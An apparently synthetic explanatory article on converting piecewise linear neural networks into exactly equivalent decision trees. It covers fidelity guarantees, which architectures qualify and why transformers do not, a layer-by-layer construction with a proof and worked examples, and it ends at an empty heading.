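# Converting neural networks into decision trees to guarantee the fidelity of explanations

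## What a fidelity guarantee claims

Converting a neural network into a decision tree means using the network's weights to build a tree of yes/no tests that returns the network's output for each input. The technique belongs to explainable AI, the part of machine learning that tries to make how models behave understandable to people. Networks are hard to read because they store what they learn in many numbers, and because the effect of one input often depends on the values of the others. Craven (1996) observed in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* that a typical network already had hundreds or thousands of these numbers in the 1990s. By contrast, a person can follow a small decision tree by hand.

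Many common explanations are not guaranteed to match the network. A saliency map is meant to highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, but a plausible map of a medical scan doesn't show whether the output depended on the highlighted patch. Another approach trains a simpler model to imitate the network and then explains the imitation. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, object that neither approach guarantees a true description of the network's behaviour. The simpler model may lack the capacity to copy the network. For explanations of single predictions, they cite work by Ghorbani in which two inputs that look the same and get the same prediction have very different explanations.

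*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) reports, citing earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues, that metrics for checking whether a finished explanation agrees with its model give conflicting results about which explanation method is correct. Exact conversion is meant to avoid this problem by constructing the explanation so that it agrees with the model.

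### Networks, trees and their tests

The simplest kind of network passes a list of numbers, the features of the input, through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. A very common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), returns the sum if it is positive (the neuron is "on") and zero otherwise (the neuron is "off").

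A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests, starting at the root and branching on each result, until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. A univariate test compares one feature with a threshold, such as "age above 50". A multivariate test compares a weighted sum of several features with a threshold. Some authors call trees of multivariate tests oblique, because with two features each test draws a slanted line. Univariate tests only draw boundaries parallel to the axes, and *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) notes that a univariate tree would in theory need infinitely many rules to reproduce a slanted boundary. A ReLU neuron switches on where a weighted sum crosses zero, so an exact tree for a ReLU network generally has to be multivariate.

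A toy network from Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, shows what comes out. Aytekin trained it to approximate y = x² on 5,000 points between −2.5 and 2.5, using leaky ReLU, a variant that multiplies negative sums by a small number (here 0.3) instead of setting them to zero. With only one feature, every test reduces to a threshold on x. After removal of the redundant tests the tree has five leaves, each holding a linear function:

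| Where x lies | Output |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

### Fidelity, accuracy and readability

Fidelity is agreement between an explanation, or the model behind it, and the network, whereas accuracy is agreement with the correct answers. At x = 2 the last leaf gives 4.11, close to the correct 4, but at x = 10 it gives 31.87, and the correct answer is 100. The tree matches the network at both points, so its fidelity is as good at 10 as at 2, even though it is much less accurate at 10.

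The network also makes errors inside the training range. At x = 0.05 its output is about −0.17, although no square is negative, and the slope there is −1. Anyone reading the tree would correctly conclude that a small increase in x lowers the network's output. This explanation is useful for finding faults in the model because it is faithful to what the network computes, including its slight errors in squaring.

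The difference between fidelity and accuracy is just as clear on real data. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks on HIGGS, a particle-physics benchmark, and the networks classified 72% of test cases correctly on average. The exact trees agreed with the networks in 100% of cases, so they made the same errors. Trees grown with C5, a standard univariate method, to imitate the same networks agreed with them in 85% of cases.

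Readability is separate from fidelity and often conflicts with it. In another test by Nguyen and colleagues, on the *occupancy* dataset, the C5 trees matched the networks on 99.95% of test cases with an average of 2.5 rules (one rule per leaf) and little more than one condition per rule. The exact trees averaged 13.5 rules with 11 conditions each, which fits the networks' ten hidden neurons and single output, and each condition can involve every feature at once. The C5 tree is plainly better as a rough summary of how those networks behave, but nobody knows what happens in the remaining 0.05% of cases.

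### Measured fidelity and fidelity by construction

A surrogate tree is a decision tree trained to imitate a network. Craven and Shavlik introduced the classic method for growing one, TREPAN, in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. The network classifies the original training examples, and where these are too few, TREPAN generates artificial examples that resemble the training data and has the network classify them too. In the published experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each test in the tree.

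TREPAN estimates what share of inputs reaches each node and how often the tree and the network disagree on those inputs. It expands the node with the highest product of these two estimates, where it expects the largest gain in fidelity. Its tests can take the form "at least m of these n conditions hold". TREPAN stops growing the tree at a set size, 15 internal nodes in the experiments, to keep it readable.

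Craven and Shavlik then measured how often the tree and the network agreed on test examples. The rates were 94.1% for diagnosing heart disease, 95.9% for predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes, 92.4% for recognising protein-coding DNA and 85.7% for recognising promoters, another kind of DNA sequence. The promoter trees matched the correct answer more often (87.6%) than they matched the network, which makes them a doubtful guide to how that network behaves.

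Craven gives two reasons for measuring fidelity on held-out data. The estimate is unbiased, since the algorithm did not use those examples, and it weights inputs by how often they occur in practice. Because of this weighting, rare inputs, which are often the ones of interest in safety work, barely affect the figure. Even if the tree and network agree on all of 1,000 randomly drawn inputs, a disagreement rate of up to about 0.3% is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, and the rate may be much higher on inputs from another source.

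The fidelity of an exact conversion can be proved without testing it on examples. Once we know which ReLU neurons are on and which are off, the rest of the network only multiplies and adds, so the calculation reduces to a single linear function of the input. The tree branches on the state of each neuron in turn, and each leaf stores the linear function for that combination of states. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) states a theorem that, for a fully connected ReLU network with a single linear or logistic output unit, the oblique tree built from the weights and biases produces the same output as the network for any input.

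Nguyen and colleagues measured the fidelity of their exact trees and reported 100% on all twenty of their tasks, with no variation. This measurement is a useful check on the conversion program. The claim about inputs outside the test set depends on the algebra.

### The guarantee as a sentence with blanks

"Faithful by construction" is too loose to check. A guarantee that someone can test, or refute, has this form:

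> Tree T gives the same output as network f, within tolerance e, for every input in domain D, and explanation E follows from T by a stated rule.

*Network f* is one particular set of weights, and further training produces a different network that needs a new tree. The entry also has to specify where the network begins and ends. Monke and colleagues leave the last layer's activation function out of the tree and apply it to the leaf's result afterwards, which is harmless as long as everyone knows it. The entry should also say whether "output" means the predicted class or the number. With a logistic output unit, the tree in the 2023 theorem predicts class 1 whenever the final sum is positive, because that is exactly when the logistic function exceeds 0.5. Agreement on the class is a weaker claim than agreement on the number, since outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as class 1.

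*Tree T* must be the tree people read. If an analyst trims it to fit on a slide, the guarantee applies only to the untrimmed version.

The tolerance *e* is zero in exact arithmetic for a network that qualifies. In practice, it can be above zero because computers round and the tree does its arithmetic in a different order from the network. Some networks also use curved activation functions, which must be replaced with straight-line approximations before a finite tree can exist. For these networks, *e* must also cover the approximation error.

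*Domain D* may be every possible input, as in the theorem, or a much smaller set. Aytekin suggests cutting off branches that no training example reached and treating any input that lands there as invalid, where the application allows it. That can be sensible, but it shrinks D, and the guarantee should be restated for the smaller domain.

A sound guarantee is most easily wasted at *explanation E*, which needs a stated rule for deriving it from the tree. Two such rules are "list the tests on the path this input followed" and "report the weight of each feature in the leaf's linear function". Monke and colleagues caution that people understand "importance" in different ways, so two analysts can draw different rankings from the same tree without either making a mistake. The tree's exactness does not support a remark such as "the model mostly relies on income", because no stated rule produces that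 remark.

The blanks also depend on each other, as in the x² network. Let T be the five leaves as printed above, and suppose that Aytekin rounded the trained values to two decimals. If D runs from −2.5 to 2.5, e is about 0.03. If D is the whole number line, no finite e exists, because an error of 0.005 in a slope causes an output error that grows without limit as x does. With unrounded coefficients, the same tree would be exact everywhere.

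### What the tree keeps of the network's inner workings

Two models can agree on every output but compute it differently. Exact conversion guarantees the same outputs and preserves part of the computation, because the path that an input follows through the full tree shows which hidden neurons are on and which are off. However, the form of each test changes. A neuron in the second layer of a network works on the outputs of the first layer, whereas the tree tests the same neuron directly on the raw features.

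Suppose neurons A and B in the first layer compute x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1, and neuron C in the second layer computes A's output minus twice B's output minus 0.5. When A and B are both on, C is on if x₁ + 3x₂ is below 1.5. When A is on and B is off, C is on if x₁ − x₂ is above 0.5. When A is off, C is always off. C therefore becomes a different test on each of these branches, even though its own weights are fixed. Aytekin calls the recombined weights in these tests effective weights, because they apply directly to the input.

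The tree therefore shows reliably which inputs switch C on, or how the output responds to a change in x₁. It is much less useful for understanding how the network organises its calculation, because the values of A and B no longer appear as quantities that later neurons share. They are absorbed into the effective weights of many separate branches. If a hidden neuron in an image network responded to wheels, the tree would express that neuron as sums over pixels. A surrogate tree preserves even less of the network's organisation. TREPAN does not use the network's internal structure at all, and Craven and Shavlik remark that it would work equally well on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no neurons.

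### From rule extraction to exact trees

Researchers wanted a fidelity guarantee before exact trees existed. Craven's survey of early work on extracting if-then rules begins with a 1988 method by Saito and Nakano, which could accept rules that disagreed with the network. Gallant's 1993 method calculated the range of activations that each rule allowed and accepted only valid rules, but these could be narrower than necessary. Craven designed TREPAN without a guarantee because he conjectured that in many domains no concise description has perfect fidelity. The conjecture has held up reasonably well, given that the size of an exact tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

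ReLU networks made exact conversion possible because they are piecewise linear. In 2018 Chu and colleagues rewrote such networks as a set of linear classifiers, one for each region of input space, and required an interpretation to be mathematically equivalent to the network. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (2019) proved that oblique trees are equivalent to a related class, the locally constant networks. In 2020 Nguyen and colleagues introduced EC-DT, which converts ReLU classifiers directly into multivariate trees. Aytekin extended the argument in 2022 to convolutional and recurrent networks and to any activation function, though a curved activation makes the tree infinitely wide, which Aytekin concedes may not be useful. Monke and colleagues found that the earlier derivations were incomplete, for example in their handling of bias terms, and lacked efficient implementations.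 Their 2025 method, RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation), comes with proofs, public code and a procedure for computing feature importance from the tree, but they report that it may still have trouble scaling to image tasks.

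## Which networks can be converted exactly

Whether a network has an exactly equivalent decision tree depends on the operations it uses, so an analyst can tell from the architecture without examining the trained weights.

Monke and colleagues require each activation function to act on one neuron at a time, have no jumps and consist of finitely many straight pieces. ReLU has two pieces, with slopes 0 and 1. Hard tanh has three, because it leaves values between −1 and 1 unchanged, raises lower values to −1 and reduces higher values to 1. A network is piecewise linear if its activation functions meet this condition and it otherwise only forms weighted sums and adds constants.

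The argument for ReLU networks carries over to this wider class. Once we know which piece each first-layer neuron is on, the activation function turns the neuron's sum z into az + c, where a and c are fixed numbers. (For hard tanh above 1, a is 0 and c is 1.) Each of the layer's outputs is then a linear function of the input features plus a constant. Second-layer neurons take weighted sums of these outputs, so their sums have the same form. We can therefore find which piece a second-layer neuron is on by comparing a weighted sum of the features with a few fixed thresholds, which is a multivariate test. The same reasoning applies to each later layer.

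An input's activation pattern records which piece of the activation function applies at each hidden neuron. Inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. With k pieces per neuron and m hidden neurons, there are at most k^m patterns, so the tree is finite.

Exact conversion into a finite tree with linear tests requires linear boundaries between regions, as well as a linear function at each leaf. A function that returns 1 inside a circle and 0 outside it is constant in each region, but its boundary is curved, and no finite tree of linear tests can reproduce that boundary exactly.

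Monke and colleagues' condition is a little stricter than necessary for conversion to a tree. For example, a step function jumps from 0 to 1, but a tree can represent it with a test at the jump. The checklist below uses a broader rule that also covers operations on several neurons at once.

1. Put the network in the mode it uses for prediction, and fix the size of the input and the length of any sequence.
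2. List every operation between input and output, including any that the code performs outside named layers, such as multiplying two computed values.
3. Accept each operation that is a weighted sum plus a constant, with coefficients that stay the same for every input.
4. Accept each remaining operation that finitely many linear tests reduce to such a sum.
5. If an operation fails, check whether it comes last, because the tree can stop just before it. A failure anywhere else usually rules out an exact tree for the whole network.

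### Layers that qualify

Fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer, can be converted exactly if their constants are handled correctly. Monke and colleagues append a 1 to the input and carry it through the network, so that each bias becomes a weight on that 1. They treat the constant c of each linear piece of the activation function the same way. Aytekin leaves c out and replaces the activation function with multiplication by its slope. This works for ReLU and leaky ReLU, whose pieces all lie on lines through the origin, but it fails for hard tanh. For inputs above 1, hard tanh has slope 0, so the multiplication gives 0 instead of 1.

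A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. It is equivalent to a fully connected layer in which many weights are zero and the others repeat. Monke and colleagues illustrate this with an image 3 pixels wide and 2 high, with three channels. Two 2×2 filters each fit in two positions, so the equivalent matrix has four rows and 18 columns, not counting bias entries. Every position counts as a separate neuron, so a single 3×3 filter on a 28×28 image produces 676 neurons to test. Each test involves only the pixels under the filter or, in deeper layers, the pixels under the chain of filters that leads to it.

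Max pooling keeps the largest value in each window of d values. Comparing every pair takes d(d − 1)/2 comparisons, which is six for a 2×2 window and 36 for a 3×3 window. In an example from Monke and colleagues, the window holds 1, 2, −1 and −4, so the comparisons identify the second value as the largest and the layer copies it. Each comparison checks whether the difference between two values is positive, and this difference is linear in the features because both values are. Keeping track of the largest value so far instead takes only d − 1 comparisons on any path, or three for a 2×2 window. Average pooling needs no tests because an average is a weighted sum.

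Skip connections add a layer's input to its output. They add no tests either, because the sum of two linear functions is linear.

A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and feeds its hidden neurons' previous outputs back in with each new input. Unrolling it over T steps gives an ordinary network with T copies of each layer, all with the same weights. Each neuron needs a test at every step, so a network with ten ReLU neurons needs 200 tests on a full path for a 20-step sequence. The sequence length has to be fixed in advance, since a tree for 20 steps has no branches for step 21. Many recurrent networks fail the checklist because they use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. The LSTM, a widely used variant, also multiplies computed values together.

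Normalisation layers rescale the values that pass through them. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both of which are fixed during prediction. If the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 4, the layer computes 0.25x − 0.5, which the analyst can merge into the neighbouring weights. Layer normalisation recalculates both statistics from the values it receives, so the divisor changes with the input. Aytekin's remark that popular normalisation layers are linear is therefore true of batch normalisation but not of layer normalisation.

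The curve is easy to see in RMSNorm, a variant that divides each value by the root mean square of all the values. The first output is 1 for the pair (1, 1) and 0.2 for (1, 7). At the midpoint, (1, 4), a straight line would give 0.6, but RMSNorm gives 0.34, and no part of the curve is straight. For this reason, *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (Su and Liu, 2026) leaves both LayerNorm and RMSNorm out of its exact piecewise linear model.

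### The final sigmoid or softmax

Classifiers usually end in a smooth function, either the sigmoid (or logistic) function for two classes or softmax for several. Softmax takes the exponential of each class's score and divides it by the sum of these exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to 1. Neither function is piecewise linear, but Monke and colleagues can end the tree at the scores because no later layer uses the function's output.

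This arrangement guarantees that the tree reproduces the network's scores and predicted class exactly. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the class with the highest score also has the highest probability, and comparing two scores is a linear test. The probabilities also match if softmax is applied to the tree's scores.

The effective weights in a leaf describe changes in the score, not in the probability. Adding 0.5 to the score of a sigmoid classifier raises the probability from 50% to 62% if the score was 0, but only from 95% to 97% if it was 3. With two classes, a 90% probability cut-off is equivalent to a score cut-off of about 2.2, which the tree can test. With three or more classes, a 90% cut-off on a softmax output has a curved boundary in the scores, which in general no finite set of linear tests can reproduce.

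### Smooth activation functions inside the network

Aytekin treats a smooth activation function such as tanh as infinitely many straight pieces, each with its own branch, so the tree for a network that uses one is infinitely wide. Allowing infinite trees makes the claim that any network is a tree nearly trivial, because any function, not just a neural network, can then be written as a tree with a separate leaf for every input.

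A finite tree requires approximating the curve with straight-line pieces, and the tolerance e must cover the resulting error. Monke and colleagues warn that more pieces make the tree larger, but they give no formula for the error, so the analyst has to work it out.

In a network with two hidden layers of five tanh neurons each and a single output score, each tanh curve can be approximated by straight lines joining its points at equal intervals from −3 to 3, with flat lines outside that range. A standard result limits the interpolation error to h²/8 times the largest second derivative, where h is the interval width. The second derivative of tanh never exceeds 0.77 in size, so intervals of 0.5 keep each neuron's error to 0.024. The flat lines are off by less than 0.005.

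These errors then pass through the network. If the absolute values of the weights into each second-layer neuron add up to at most 2, first-layer errors of up to 0.024 shift that neuron's input sum by at most 2 × 0.024. The slope of tanh is never above 1, so the neuron does not enlarge this shift, but its own approximation adds up to another 0.024. If the absolute values of the weights into the output add up to at most 3, the score is off by at most 3 × (2 × 0.024 + 0.024), or about 0.22, for every possible input.

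| Pieces per neuron | Largest error per neuron | Largest error in the score | Maximum number of paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.096 | 0.87 | 1.1 billion |
| 14 | 0.024 | 0.22 | 290 billion |
| 26 | 0.006 | 0.054 | 140 trillion |

With ReLU, the same ten neurons would give at most 1,024 paths. Halving the intervals in the table cuts the error to about a quarter each time but multiplies the maximum number of paths, first by about 270 and then by almost 500.

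With 14 pieces, the tolerance e in the guarantee becomes 0.22 instead of zero. If the network predicts one class for positive scores and the other for negative scores, the tree is guaranteed to predict the same class only when its score is more than 0.22 away from zero. The weights in this example are rather small. If the weights into each neuron added up to 10, each further layer could multiply the earlier errors by 10, and the bound for a deep network would soon be too wide to use.

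GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, bends about as sharply as tanh and needs about as many pieces for the same error per neuron. Its slope reaches 1.13, so it can enlarge errors slightly at each layer. Someone who is free to retrain the network can instead switch to ReLU or hard tanh and convert the new network exactly, but the guarantee then covers only the new network.

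### Why standard transformers do not qualify

Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represent each token as a list of numbers. An attention layer uses fixed weights to compute three further lists for each token: a query, a key and a value. To score a pair of tokens, it multiplies the query of one by the key of the other, number by number, and adds up the products. For each token, softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer returns the weighted average of the values.

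The queries, keys and values are linear functions of the layer's input, but the scores are not. If a query is (a, b) and a key is (c, d), the score is ac + bd. With the query fixed at (1, 0), the score is c, which a linear test can handle. In a transformer, all four numbers depend on the input, and the boundary where ac + bd equals zero is curved. As with the circle, a finite number of linear tests cannot reproduce it exactly. Softmax then transforms the scores nonlinearly, and the layer multiplies the resulting weights by values that also depend on the input.

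Other parts of the architecture also cause problems for exact conversion. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) lists RMSNorm and smooth activation functions (SwiGLU in Llama 3, GELU in Gemma 3 and Swish in Qwen 3) among the nonlinear parts of current open models. Replacing the curved part of SwiGLU with ReLU would still leave a product of two computed quantities.

A finite tree with linear tests and linear leaves can only compute a piecewise linear function. A standard transformer is not piecewise linear, so no such tree can match it exactly over a continuous range of inputs. If D contains only texts of ten tokens, an exact lookup table exists, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 it would need about 10^47 rows.

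Su and Liu nevertheless look for piecewise linear structure in attention by studying the limit in which softmax gives all the weight to the token with the highest score. If the keys are fixed, the queries that select a particular token form a region with flat sides, which linear tests can describe. In the full layer the keys also vary with the input, and they note that the conditions are then generally quadratic. Their counts of linear regions apply to a simplified model with fixed keys and no normalisation. Even in that model, with 512 tokens and eight attention heads (units that work in parallel), their upper bound on the combinations of selected tokens in one layer is on the order of 512^8, or about 5 × 10^21.

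Su and Liu also prove that ordinary softmax approaches this limit exponentially fast away from ties. As a rough calculation, if one token out of 100 leads all the others by 10 points, the others together get at most 99 × exp(−10) of the weight, or about 0.45%. With a lead of 1 point, the same formula gives 36, which is useless as a bound because a share cannot exceed 1. An error bound of this kind would be tight only for inputs where one token has a clear lead in every head and every layer.

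Replacing softmax with a piecewise linear function is not enough to make a transformer piecewise linear, because attention still multiplies terms that depend on the input. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) studies transformers that use sparsemax, a piecewise linear substitute for softmax. It formulates the exact calculation of their robustness to input changes as an optimisation problem, which still has quadratic constraints. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) is part of ongoing research on certifying attention, but a robustness certificate only bounds the network's behaviour over a set of inputs and does not provide a decision tree. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) covers the reverse direction. Transformers can approximate piecewise linear functions, but that does not make them piecewise linear themselves.

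Golden obtains a nearly exact linear description of unmodified language models, but only for one input at a time. The method freezes the divisor in RMSNorm, the nonlinear factor in the activation function and the attention weights at their values for that input. The remaining computation is linear and, at 32-bit precision, reproduces the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million. Such a description holds throughout a linear region of a ReLU network, but in a transformer the frozen values change with the input, and Golden reports that the match does not extend even to nearby inputs.

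The domain D of Golden's result is therefore a single point. Agreement at a single point is easy to achieve, because for any nonzero input some matrix produces the required output. If Golden's matrices are informative, it is because of how the method derives them from the model's weights.

### What the published code can convert

Monke and colleagues derive exact conversions for convolutional, pooling and recurrent layers and explain which matrices to swap in their algorithm, but their implementation handles only fully connected networks. Their experiments, in which tree and network agreed up to machine precision, also cover only fully connected networks. They may have added the other layers to the public code since November 2025. Aytekin shows trees for two toy networks, both fully connected with four hidden neurons.

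For a small convolutional network, the analyst can get around this gap by writing each convolution as a matrix, merging any batch normalisation into it, and giving the result to the program as a fully connected network. Max pooling after a ReLU layer can be rewritten too, because the larger of two values a and b equals ReLU(a) + ReLU(b − a) whenever a is not negative. For example, if a is 2 and b is 5, the sum is 2 + 3 = 5. Larger windows take several such steps. The analyst should compare the rewritten network with the original on a few hundred inputs before converting it, because the tree will reproduce any mistake made in the rewriting, such as a misplaced matrix row.

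## Building the equivalent tree step by step

ReLU multiplies a neuron's sum by 1 when the neuron is on and by 0 when it is off. So a tree can test one neuron at a time, layer by layer, while the analyst tracks how each later neuron depends on the raw input.

### From layers to effective weights

A weight matrix is a table with one row for each neuron in a layer and one column for each number the layer receives. Multiplying the matrix by the list of incoming numbers gives all the neurons' sums at once. W₀ is the matrix of the first hidden layer, W₁ that of the second, and so on up to the output layer. The first column holds the biases, which multiply the constant 1 at the front of the input x. To pass this 1 on to later layers, Monke and colleagues add a top row of a 1 followed by zeros to each hidden layer's matrix.

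For a given activation pattern, applying ReLU to layer i means multiplying its sums by a diagonal matrix Aᵢ, which has zeros everywhere except on its main diagonal. The diagonal holds a 1 for each neuron that is on, a 0 for each neuron that is off, and always a 1 for the constant. With two hidden layers, the output before any final sigmoid or softmax is

> W₂ A₂ W₁ A₁ W₀ x

The first layer stands next to x because it acts on x first. For a fixed pattern, all five matrices are tables of known numbers, so we can multiply them together without knowing x. Doing this one layer at a time gives the effective weights:

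> D₀ = W₀, and then Dᵢ = Wᵢ Aᵢ Dᵢ₋₁ for each later layer

Each row of Dᵢ holds the effective weights and constant of one neuron in layer i + 1. The row has one entry per input feature and one for the constant, however deep the neuron is. Tests therefore don't get longer with depth, but they get more varied because every pattern in the earlier layers produces its own Dᵢ.

Other piecewise linear activation functions only need a different Aᵢ. The slope of the current piece goes on the diagonal, and its constant goes in the first column.

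### The algorithm and its proof

For a ReLU network, the steps are as follows.

1. Put a 1 at the front of the input, write each layer's weights and biases as one matrix, and set D₀ = W₀.
2. At the root, multiply the first hidden neuron's row of D₀ by the input and test whether the result is above zero. Draw one branch for "on" and one for "off".
3. At the end of each branch, test the next neuron of the layer with its own row of D₀. Continue until every neuron in the layer has its own level of the tree.
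4. At the end of each branch, write the answers on the diagonal of A₁ and calculate D₁ = W₁ A₁ D₀. The answers differ between branches, so each branch gets its own D₁.
5. Test the neurons of the second hidden layer in the same way, using the rows of the branch's own D₁, and carry on through the last hidden layer.
6. Store the last matrix on each branch in a leaf. It holds the linear function for the output, or one function per class if the network has several outputs. Apply any final sigmoid or softmax to the leaf's result.

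We can prove by induction on the layers that the tree and the network give the same output for any input x. Suppose that when x reaches the tests for layer i, multiplying the branch's Dᵢ₋₁ by x gives the sums that the network computes in that layer. This is true at the root, because D₀ = W₀. Each test checks whether one of these sums is above zero, so its result matches the state of the corresponding neuron. Multiplying the sums by Aᵢ therefore gives the layer's ReLU outputs, and multiplying those by Wᵢ gives the network's sums for the next layer. This product is Dᵢx, so the assumption also holds for the next layer. Each test has exactly one result for x, so x reaches exactly one leaf, and the function stored there returns the network's output.

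The proof holds for any weights. It also shows that when a neuron's sum is exactly zero, both branches lead to the same output, because ReLU returns zero whether we count the neuron as on or off. Rounding can push an input that lies almost on a boundary onto the wrong side, but the two leaf functions nearly agree there, so the output hardly changes.

### A small network in full

The following network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second:

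- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- g = ReLU(h₁ − h₂ + 0.5)
- y = 2g − 0.5

The rows of D₀ for h₁ and h₂, written with the constant first, are (0, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1). The first level of the tree therefore tests whether x₁ − x₂ > 0, and the second tests whether x₁ + x₂ − 1 > 0. This gives four branches, each with a different test for g.

If h₁ and h₂ are both on, the sum for g is (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.5, which simplifies to 1.5 − 2x₂. The matching row of D₁ is (1.5, 0, −2). If h₂ is off, the 0 for h₂ in A₁ removes both its weights and its bias of −1, so the sum for g becomes x₁ − x₂ + 0.5.

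| h₁ | h₂ | Sum for g | g is on if |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.5 | always |
| on | off | x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 | x₁ − x₂ > −0.5 |
| off | on | 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ < 1.5 |
| on | on | 1.5 − 2x₂ | x₂ < 0.75 |

Each leaf function doubles the sum for g and then subtracts 0.5. If g is off, the leaf function is −0.5. The patterns below list h₁, h₂ and g in that order, with 1 for on and 0 for off.

| Pattern | Inputs that reach the leaf | y |
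|---|---|---|
| 000 | none | −0.5 |
| 001 | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0.5 |
| 010 | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 011 | x₁ ≤ x₂ and 1 < x₁ + x₂ < 1.5 | 2.5 − 2x₁ − 2x₂ |
| 100 | none | −0.5 |
| 101 | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5 |
| 110 | x₁ > x₂ and x₂ ≥ 0.75 | −0.5 |
| 111 | x₁ > x₂, x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₂ < 0.75 | 2.5 − 4x₂ |

Patterns 000 and 100 are infeasible. Whenever h₂ is off, the sum for g is at least 0.5, so g must be on. The algorithm still produces these two leaves because it draws both branches at every test without checking whether any input can take them.

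The input (0.9, 0.4) serves as a check. In the network, h₁ is 0.5, h₂ is 0.3, g is 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.7, and y is 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9. In the tree, x₁ − x₂ = 0.5, x₁ + x₂ − 1 = 0.3 and 1.5 − 2x₂ = 0.7 are all above zero, so the input reaches leaf 111. The formula at that leaf gives the same output, 2.5 − 4 × 0.4 = 0.9.

Another check doesn't require running the network. ReLU networks are continuous, so neighbouring leaf functions must agree on their shared boundary. Where leaves 101 and 111 meet, x₁ equals 1 − x₂, and substituting this into 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5 gives 2.5 − 4x₂, as it should. If someone forgot to switch off a bias, the two functions would usually differ at the boundary.

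The leaf functions show how the output depends on x₁, which is not obvious from the weights. Both first-layer neurons depend on x₁, but in leaf 111 their x₁ terms cancel in g, so the output does not depend on x₁. In leaf 101, h₂ is off, so nothing cancels and the output rises by 2 for each unit of x₁.

The order of the tests is much less informative. TREPAN and other methods that grow a tree from examples choose each test by how much it contributes to the prediction, so the tests near the root tend to matter most. Here h₁ is at the root only because it comes first in the weight matrix. Swapping h₁ and h₂ would give a different tree with the same eight leaf functions. The only constraint is that each layer's tests must come after those of earlier layers, because they depend on the earlier results.

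### How published methods organise the calculation

Nguyen and colleagues first build a tree that records only the "on" and "off" branches. For each leaf, they then trace the path back to the root and work out the tests and the leaf function from the weights. They keep weights and biases in separate tables. To switch a neuron off, they set its outgoing weights to zero, which has the same effect as the 0 in Aᵢ.

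The algorithm printed in the paper has its inequality signs reversed. For a neuron that is off, it lists the condition that the sum is above zero. In the worked network, a program that followed the printed algorithm would send the input (0.9, 0.4) to leaf 000 and return −0.5 instead of 0.9. The mistake is probably only in the printed version, since the trees in the paper's experiments matched the networks in every test case.

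Monke and colleagues calculate the effective weights as they build the tree and store them in each node, which avoids repeating the same multiplications for every leaf below a shared branch. Each node also stores an identification number, the activation pattern so far and the training examples that pass through it. Their program creates nodes only for patterns that occur in the training data, so it does not build the full tree described above.

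Aytekin gives a short procedure for making a single prediction without building the tree. It takes one input, updates the effective weights layer by layer according to which neurons are on or off, and ends with the linear function for that input. For (0.9, 0.4), this gives 2.5 − 4x₂ without computing the other seven leaves. The tree is needed to find where that function stops applying and what replaces it.

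### Aytekin's network for y = x²

The network that Aytekin fitted to y = x² shows how the construction works with trained weights. It has two hidden layers of two neurons each, so the full tree has four levels and 16 leaves. The first-layer neurons give the tests x < −1.16 and x < 0.32. The thresholds for the second-layer neurons depend on the answers:

| Answers to the first two tests | Third test | Fourth test | Leaves that inputs can reach |
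|---|---|---|---|
| x is at least 0.32 | x > 1 | x < −0.1 | 2 |
| x is from −1.16 up to 0.32 | x > 0.54 | x < 0.11 | 2 |
| x is below −1.16 | x > 0.39 | x < −0.38 | 1 |
| x is below −1.16 but at least 0.32 | x > 0.52 | x < −0.7 | 0 |

On each row that some input can satisfy, at least one of the later tests has only one possible answer. For example, a number above 0.32 cannot be below −0.1. Removing such tests reduces the tree to the five leaves already listed for this network.

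Aytekin concludes from the five-leaf tree that the network has failed to learn that x² is symmetric, because the boundaries at −1.16, 0.11, 0.32 and 1 are not symmetric around zero. The network's function is asymmetric, but less so than the boundaries suggest. The leaf functions give 4.11 at x = 2 and 4.12 at x = −2. Within the training range, the largest difference between the outputs at x and −x is about 0.24, at x = 1.

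The network loses accuracy far from zero, as in the earlier example of x = 10, because the outermost leaves have no outer limit. But contrary to the other conclusion, the decline does not begin at the boundaries, x = −1.16 and x = 1. The output is 0.36 too low at x = 1 but only 0.11 too high at x = 2, and the error stays below about 0.41 up to x = 2.5, the end of the training range. The boundaries mark where the network changes from one line to another, so the analyst has to compare each line with the correct answers to find out where it is accurate.

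### Typed affine decision structures

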